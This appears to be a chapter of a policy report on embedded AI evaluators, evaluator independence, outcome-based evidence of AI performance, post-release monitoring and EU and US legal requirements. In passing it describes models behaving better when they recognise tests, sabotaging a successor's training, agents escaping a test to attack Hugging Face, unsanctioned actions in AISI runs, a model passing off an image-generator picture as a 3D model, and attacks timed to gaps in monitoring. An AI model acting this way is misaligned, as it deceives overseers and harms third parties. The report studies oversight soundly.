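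Goodfire's role differs from the others'. It will help monitor and debug training, and its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could make the models safer, but it probably doesn't count as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

### Is testing the finished model enough?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for external evaluators working inside developers. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might sabotage the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also recognise that it is being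 tested and behave better than usual.

The Hugging Face attack supports the first two arguments. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, so a test of a finished product would have come too late. The staff on call had also let the evaluation continue after an early alert. The third argument for embedding is weaker, because a model could also recognise tests that an embedded evaluator designs. But embedding does let the evaluator read records of ordinary internal use, when the model has less reason to treat its task as a test.

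Outside tests are still useful. AISI found serious misbehaviour by two developers' models in its own evaluation, without working inside either company. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. They recommend that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. By that standard, Apollo's four-month project, with two reports, is a reasonable trial but not yet ongoing oversight.

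### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can have excellent access and still learn little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. One difficulty is a lack of time. Reading all 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face case at one minute each would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, but the three investigators had a combined 18 working days on the premises.

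Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that she also said repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Few outsiders have access to the weights of the leading closed models, so others may be unable to reproduce an embedded team's findings.

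Evaluators also disagree about what to do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A claim like this gives the evaluator a definite question and makes it harder for the developer to change the subject if the answer is bad.

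Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, doubts that the field is ready for this. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

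The two approaches are partly compatible, since an evaluator can test a claim and publish the evidence. The choice between them matters most when time is short. Verification suits a precise claim that the developer has already made, but the evaluator might spend months on it and never look at a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. For now, Cotra's approach seems better for finding unknown risks, and Apollo's for holding a company to its claims.

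### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some safety information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing resources and training. It described its redactions from the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anybody who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count this as a safety reason, but it also serves Anthropic commercially by protecting its lead.

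Evaluators could leak information, especially since they work with several competing companies. Anthropic says this is why it normally withholds model architecture, which it considers risky to share and seldom relevant to risk. It also keeps the rest of METR's staff separate from the embedded team. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that show the concern is reasonable. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

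Embedding can reduce this risk because evaluators who work on the developer's computers don't need to copy sensitive files to their own. Charnock and colleagues count stronger security as one of the main advantages. But embedding protects only the raw material and doesn't determine how much of the evidence evaluators can publish.

METR thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. But developers can also use this check to remove embarrassing evidence, and only they and the evaluator know which kind of material was removed. A third party with access to the full text could settle disputes over redactions, but neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's appear to include one.

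### Can employees speak freely to evaluators?

Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversations with staff, who know which records are incomplete and which warnings were ignored. Apollo cannot publish what staff say in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI control over testimony that no documents support.

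This became a practical concern when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

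The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to disclose. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. Clear written rules on what staff may say would help, as would a promise not to punish honest answers. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers considered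 the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

### Which safeguards of independence exist?

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for evaluators independent of the company, several evaluating organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and as much access as highly privileged employees have. The arrangements of late 2026 partly meet some of these conditions.

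METR has the clearest funding rule, since it takes no payment for any of its assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, and neither source exists yet. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but a client that dislikes a finding can still hire another firm.

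Evaluators' ties to AI companies can be social as well as financial. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR's critical reviews are evidence that its social ties haven't made it uncritical, but the point about authority is harder to answer.

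Disclosure of redactions has improved quickly. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the whole text of its report. By November, both METR and Apollo had the right to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Evaluators without this right should disclose that they lack it, because readers may otherwise assume that nothing important was removed.

Both companies also work with several evaluators, but these evaluators mostly study different questions. At Anthropic, SecureBio reviews biological and chemical risks while METR studies loss of control, so neither can catch the other's mistakes. Anthropic hopes eventually to have several teams with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. If two of them examined the same evidence and disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on the evaluator.

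None of these agreements gives evaluators a full right to publish. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without permission, but Anthropic decides which supporting details METR may include. Evaluators also have little protection from retaliation. The most effective retaliation would be not to invite an evaluator back, and the companies have not set up independent funding to support one after an unwelcome report.

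These evaluators have only the access rights that the developer chose to grant. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a government and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

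## Do good scores correspond to good results in the world?

An evaluator working inside the company that makes the invoice agent could establish exactly how the agent repaired 75% of the test faults. The company's customers would rather know whether they will receive fewer wrong invoices. Someone has to link the score to an observable outcome to find that out, and counting complaints after the launch is not enough.

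### What an outcome needs before it counts as evidence

Suppose complaints about wrong invoices fall from 40 a month to 20 after a company starts using the agent. Several things other than good repairs could have caused the drop.

The company may have picked the measure after seeing the results. If it tracked ten unrelated measures, and each had a 5% chance of improving noticeably by luck, there was a 40% chance that at least one would. It should therefore name the outcome, and the size of change that would count as success, before the agent starts work. Someone other than the agent should also do the counting, because an agent that sorts the company's mail could halve the number of recorded complaints by filing half of them as questions.

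Evaluators should also compare the drop with the change at a similar company that didn't use the agent. If complaints at that company fell from 40 to 30 over the same months, perhaps because the busy season had ended, then the agent prevented about 10 complaints, not 20. Finally, the result has to arrive while it can still affect a decision, so a study has little practical use if it finishes after people have stopped using the agent.

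### Forecasts and laboratory measurements

Weather forecasts meet these conditions unusually well. Evaluators can record where an AI model predicts the centre of a hurricane will be in five days, then measure the error and compare it with the official forecast's error for the same storm. Nobody can influence the hurricane's path. A better result on one storm proves little, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share most of their errors, so evaluators need many storms, preferably over several seasons.

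For questions such as whether a government will fall by June, a forecaster gives a probability, and evaluators often use the Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose there are ten events, of which eight happen:

| Forecast for every event | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 |
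| 80% | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.20 |

The score penalises the overconfident forecaster, who was right about the direction eight times out of ten. But if about 80% of such events happen, anyone could have scored 0.16 by forecasting 80% each time, without knowing anything about these ten. A forecasting benchmark therefore needs a simple rule or a group of human forecasters to compare the model with.

It also needs questions whose answers don't exist yet, so that no model can have seen the answers in training or look them up. Scoring therefore has to wait until the events happen.

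Laboratory tests can check a model's designs, just as events can check its forecasts. If a model designs proteins to attach to a chosen target, a laboratory can make them and measure which ones bind, regardless of how convincing the designs looked. The share that bind is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how difficult the targets were, how strong an attachment counts as binding, and how many designs were discarded before the laboratory made any. A success rate of 10% would be excellent if established methods achieved 1%, but poor if they achieved 30%. A protein that binds would also need much more work before it could become a medicine.

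### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

No instrument can measure whether a repair to a program is good enough to keep, so the best available judgment comes from the people who would have to maintain the code. METR therefore asked maintainers to review changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its headline result is that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes, but this figure depends on a correction.

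METR (2026) covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, with changes by five models. The share of changes that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average and would have had their work accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

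The correction treats the maintainers' rejections of human changes as noise, because the projects had accepted all of those changes. This seems broadly right. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been over details. METR found much the same gap when it counted any change rated above 80% as a success, so the result doesn't depend on how strict the maintainers were about details.

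Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. The maintainers ignored missing tests, and METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review. The humans had the advantage of earlier feedback, and the maintainers may have recognised a few of their old changes. These are good reasons not to read the study as a contest between people and AI, and METR didn't intend it as one.

The tests could have been too strict as well as too lax. OpenAI found many overly strict tests among the benchmark's hardest problems, but such tests mattered little in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found valid work on only one task.

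Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not solving the problem at all. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, benchmark scores clearly improved but the share of changes maintainers accepted hardly rose, because many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. This is much weaker evidence than the gap itself, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that led the field when released.

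### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmarks come closer to the market by using jobs that someone once paid for. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, which the center built with Scale Labs. According to the news site The Decoder, the index has 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's is at least as good.

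When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six. Less than eight months later, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50, because its tokens cost more. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average price of $600 for the human work. Actual spending was probably lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the 16% of projects that succeeded.

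The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. It adjusted this judge until it matched the human results for earlier models, at about 3%. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

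One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which is the same kind of computer work that the agents do badly. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress between human reviews. But a grader that was accurate on last year's models may be badly wrong on this year's, and only a new human check will reveal the error.

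The index also casts doubt on the popular practice of using METR's time horizons to predict how well AI will do other work. That practice relies on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. In the index's freelance projects, AI's success rate did not fall as the time a person would need rose. Current models finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, and fail at others, such as transcribing music, that a skilled person does quickly. A horizon of 11 hours on software tasks is therefore very little evidence that a model can do an 11-hour architecture job.

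Scores vary widely with the standard that the work must meet. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from professional workflows with verifiable outcomes, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. The sixth-placed model has 41%, only six fewer tasks, so the ranking is not very informative. Employers may set a higher standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees. This is one employer's opinion of its own kind of work, but that opinion would decide whether Epoch AI gave the work to a model.

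In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect usefulness to rise with scores, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Freelancers also have to work out what clients want and adapt when clients change their minds, which a benchmark with a fixed brief doesn't test. So even a score near 100% would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

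An agent running a simulated business, unlike one given a fixed brief, has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions, and evaluators can score it by the money it makes. Profit is harder to dispute than a rubric score. But the customers and suppliers are also software, and an agent can make a large profit by exploiting a weakness in them that real ones don't have.

### Does AI make people faster?

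The best evidence of what AI contributes comes from randomised trials, which assign AI to people or tasks by chance. In METR's first trial, in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task and compared the times. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Few people had expected this, because leading models could already resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves. The trial is strong evidence against treating such a score as a forecast of time saved, at least for experts working on code they know well.

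METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but calls these data very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

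The trouble was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would save eight hours on four of them and one hour on each of the other six, or 38% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 20%, even if the remaining tasks are randomised perfectly.

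METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some tasks went unfinished when AI was forbidden, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit before the random assignment. The higher estimate fits METR's explanation, because the tasks held back presumably had even larger expected benefits. The reanalysis can't measure the speed-up on those tasks because nobody recorded how long they took.

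One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (gives an already trained model further training). The pilot randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

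In METR's pilot, nobody could hold back a task or had to give up AI, and the outcome included a script's running time, which can be measured with a clock. But because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI, and a single task is a narrow basis for claims about research in general. The pilot is better evidence that newer models have become more useful than it is of how useful they are.

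### More code, but how much more software?

Companies often measure AI's contribution by the amount of code their staff produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers do much besides coding, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled how much a researcher there gets done, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about quality looks especially doubtful after the maintainer study, and counting lines can't test it.

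An evaluation that measures only activity can miss how much smaller the gains are in later outcomes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of developers who use AI tools. Their coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than developers without AI. Adoption of the tools also brought more releases to popular app stores, but no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

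Downloads aren't a perfect measure of value either. People have limited time for new apps, and a program a company writes for its own staff may be very useful without appearing in an app store.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that AI coding tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. The study used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, which adopted the tools at different times. It compared the change at companies that had just adopted the tools with the change over the same months at companies that hadn't. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, which probably explains part of the loss. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

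This kind of comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because companies choose when to adopt. If they tend to buy AI tools just as they begin to expand, some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway. But the study covers hundreds of companies doing their normal work, a scale no trial of developers has approached. Its account of the bottleneck is also consistent with what METR's maintainers did. A person has to catch code that passes the tests but isn't ready, and that work grows with the amount of code.

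### What monitoring after release can supply

Trials are slow and expensive. When METR published its maintainer study in March 2026, the newest model in it was several months old. Monitoring a product in use should be quicker and cheaper, because the product already has users.

Monitoring of deployed AI systems is still at an early stage in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) lists the problems that practitioners face but does not recommend a method. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Much of the report rests on what participants said, so it is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common each one is.

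The most basic problem is that the right answer may be unknown. A benchmark includes the right answers, but after a system is released, people often learn them late, at great expense or never. The invoice company might not discover a wrong total until an accountant checks the books a year later. Users can report only the mistakes they notice, and one workshop participant expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

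Companies often don't know who is using a system, or for what. Employees may put work questions to a chatbot through a personal account. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's product learns how it performs there only if that firm shares the information. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without telling the developer. Collecting more data would fill some of these gaps, but the records can contain private conversations, and the law may forbid sharing them. Research approval also takes time. One participant described waiting months for permission to run field studies, even ones exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

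Another possible measure is the number of incidents, meaning cases where a system caused harm or nearly did. Rao and colleagues report that the field lacks a central body to receive reports, that existing databases each use their own criteria, and that companies have little incentive to contribute. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more harm, more users or more news coverage. Without knowing how many people used the system, readers can't turn the count into a rate.

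Small harms to many people are especially easy to miss. If a faulty repair overcharged each of 100,000 customers by a dollar, the total would be serious, but perhaps none of them would complain. Only someone who compared the invoices with the orders would find the overcharge.

Scores and field results can also differ for mundane reasons. Kirgis and colleagues mention web agents held up by pop-ups and by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A model could become much better at everything else and still be of little use for booking a flight.

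Evaluators could easily improve on current practice by attaching a prediction to each score. Before release, the makers of the invoice agent could write down that they expect customers to undo between 5% and 10% of its repairs within 30 days. If customers undid 25%, the makers would know that their benchmark had overstated the agent's performance, and by about how much. Papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed also recommend comparing results from before and after release. After several models, a developer would have a record of how well its benchmark predicts results in use, which almost no benchmark has today.

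### Harms too rare or too grave to wait for

None of this seems to help with the claims that matter most for safety. Suppose a developer claims that its models have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Waiting for the outcome would be absurd, because only a catastrophe could settle the matter quickly.

Going years without a rare event proves very little about how rare it is. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore take about 30,000 years without the event. Counting an agent's runs instead of years doesn't solve this, even though it can complete millions in a month, because the runs come from the same model and are not independent in the way the formula requires. The model could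 have a flaw that appears only in an unusual situation, and none of the runs may have included that situation. Next year's model will also differ from this year's, so this year's record doesn't automatically apply to it.

The usual way to study rare accidents is to count near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of planes that came too close, because these are much more common than collisions and have many of the same causes. AI now has near misses too. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put the true rate under those conditions between about 4% and 15%. The count measures an observable outcome, and the estimate is fairly precise by the standards of AI safety.

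Estimating the chance of a catastrophe takes further steps. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in 1 run in 100, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, and staff fail to stop 1 in 10 of the attempts it misses. Multiplying these gives 1 serious failure in 10,000 runs. Evaluators can measure the first figure by counting attempts and the other two with staged attempts and drills.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure already allows for the steps before it, which is the weakest point of the reply. An agent might attempt something dangerous mainly when it has found a gap in the monitoring. A monitor that caught 9 in 10 staged attempts could then miss 9 in 10 real ones, making the risk nine times as high as estimated. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring for a similar reason, since some systems seem to act differently when they are being watched.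 There is no data on the last step, from a serious failure to a catastrophe, so any figure for it rests on argument, and experts disagree widely about it.

Near misses are also useful only if people recognise them. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders failed to recognise the agents' messages as near misses. A participant in the NIST workshops said that finance has well-developed ways of spotting early signs of harm, while other fields are still developing them. Until developers agree on what counts as a near miss, a company with good monitoring will report more near misses than a careless one and may look more dangerous.

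Outcomes can't confirm that the risk of catastrophe is very low, but they can refute claims on which such an estimate depends. If a developer says it would notice within an hour that an agent was attacking another company, one attack that goes unnoticed for days would disprove that claim. Most safety cases contain several such claims about monitors, staff and containment, and evaluators can test them long before any catastrophe.

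A developer's report of no near misses means little until outsiders know how many the developer would have caught. Outsiders could find out by staging incidents without warning the people who watch the monitors. A year with no reported near misses is mildly reassuring if the monitors and staff catch 18 of 20 staged incidents, but mostly reflects poor monitoring if they catch only 5. The staged incidents have to be realistic, which is difficult when the worst ones would involve behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

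## What do laws, standards and pledges require?

Developers can mostly decide whether to stage such incidents and what to show outsiders. The EU, three American states and the White House have begun to set rules or collect promises, but these mainly commit developers to writing documents and publishing some of them. So far only Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit, and the requirement starts in 2028.

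### Logs of high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules. They apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. They probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent, because repairing accounting software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations where the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, helping the provider (the company that sells it) monitor it after release, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

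The article lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A company that sells another kind of system, such as recruitment software, has to work out for itself which events to log and whether to include the model version or the full prompt.

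Articles 19 and 26 require both providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for some uses. A rejected job applicant who begins to suspect the software a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what, and a list of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't record that. For example, a log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether the recruiter had opened the application. Regulators may well accept less than the paper calls for, since Article 12 gives little detail about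 which events to record.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law delays all the high-risk obligations, including those in the three articles. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

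### Logs of the tests themselves

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires logs of the tests that justified their release as well as logs of their use. Article 12 covers only logs of use, but Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to include test logs and signed, dated test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years, whereas the minimum for logs of use is six months. The Act doesn't define a test log, so a provider might try to satisfy the requirement with a table of scores. Authorities can request the documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

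The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them with up-to-date methods and to document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Annex XI requires a description of the evaluation methods and results, but neither provision mentions transcripts.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also keep their documentation for ten years.

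Five sample transcripts would help an official understand what a test was like, but would rarely reveal cheating. If an agent cheated in 5% of its runs, five random transcripts would include a cheating run only 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more transcripts if the developer still has them.

The Code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing if its model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then justify the omission in its report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could reward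 a developer for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American agency mentioned below has comparable power to test a model against its developer's wishes.

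How the Act applies to a developer's own tests is less clear. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. When an agent escapes from a sealed-off test and attacks another company, as happened to Hugging Face, lawyers could argue either that the test was exempt or that it took place in real-world conditions.

### What American states make developers publish

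California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 2027, and neither law requires an audit.

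Illinois copied most of this and added an audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

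Each of them must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule is looser than METR's policy of taking no payment.

The auditor has a legal right to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this information on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed.

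Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that threatens security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, unless the description would do harm. The developer still controls the redactions, as it does under today's voluntary agreements, but it can't refuse the audit or suppress the whole report.

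A bigger limitation is that auditors will check whether each company complies with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily while one with an ambitious framework fails. The law also does not specify how deep the audit must go, whereas the AI Assurance Levels try to.

The same part of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check compliance with that clause, an auditor might have to examine the evaluations behind a claim that a model is safe. But the framework and audit provisions require developers to keep only the audit report and the unredacted versions of what they publish. They do not require developers to keep transcripts, so the best evidence may no longer exist when the audit takes place.

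Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These are mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A near miss like the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

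Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the larger fine is only 0.6% of a year's revenue, so a critical audit report may do more damage.

### Rules for the auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which auditors must register before carrying out a covered audit.

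These laws regulate people who perform audits but don't require developers to commission any. They define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A review of a developer's SB 53 framework seems to fit that definition. A test of whether a model can hack a server might not, so an evaluator such as METR could need to register for only some of its work.

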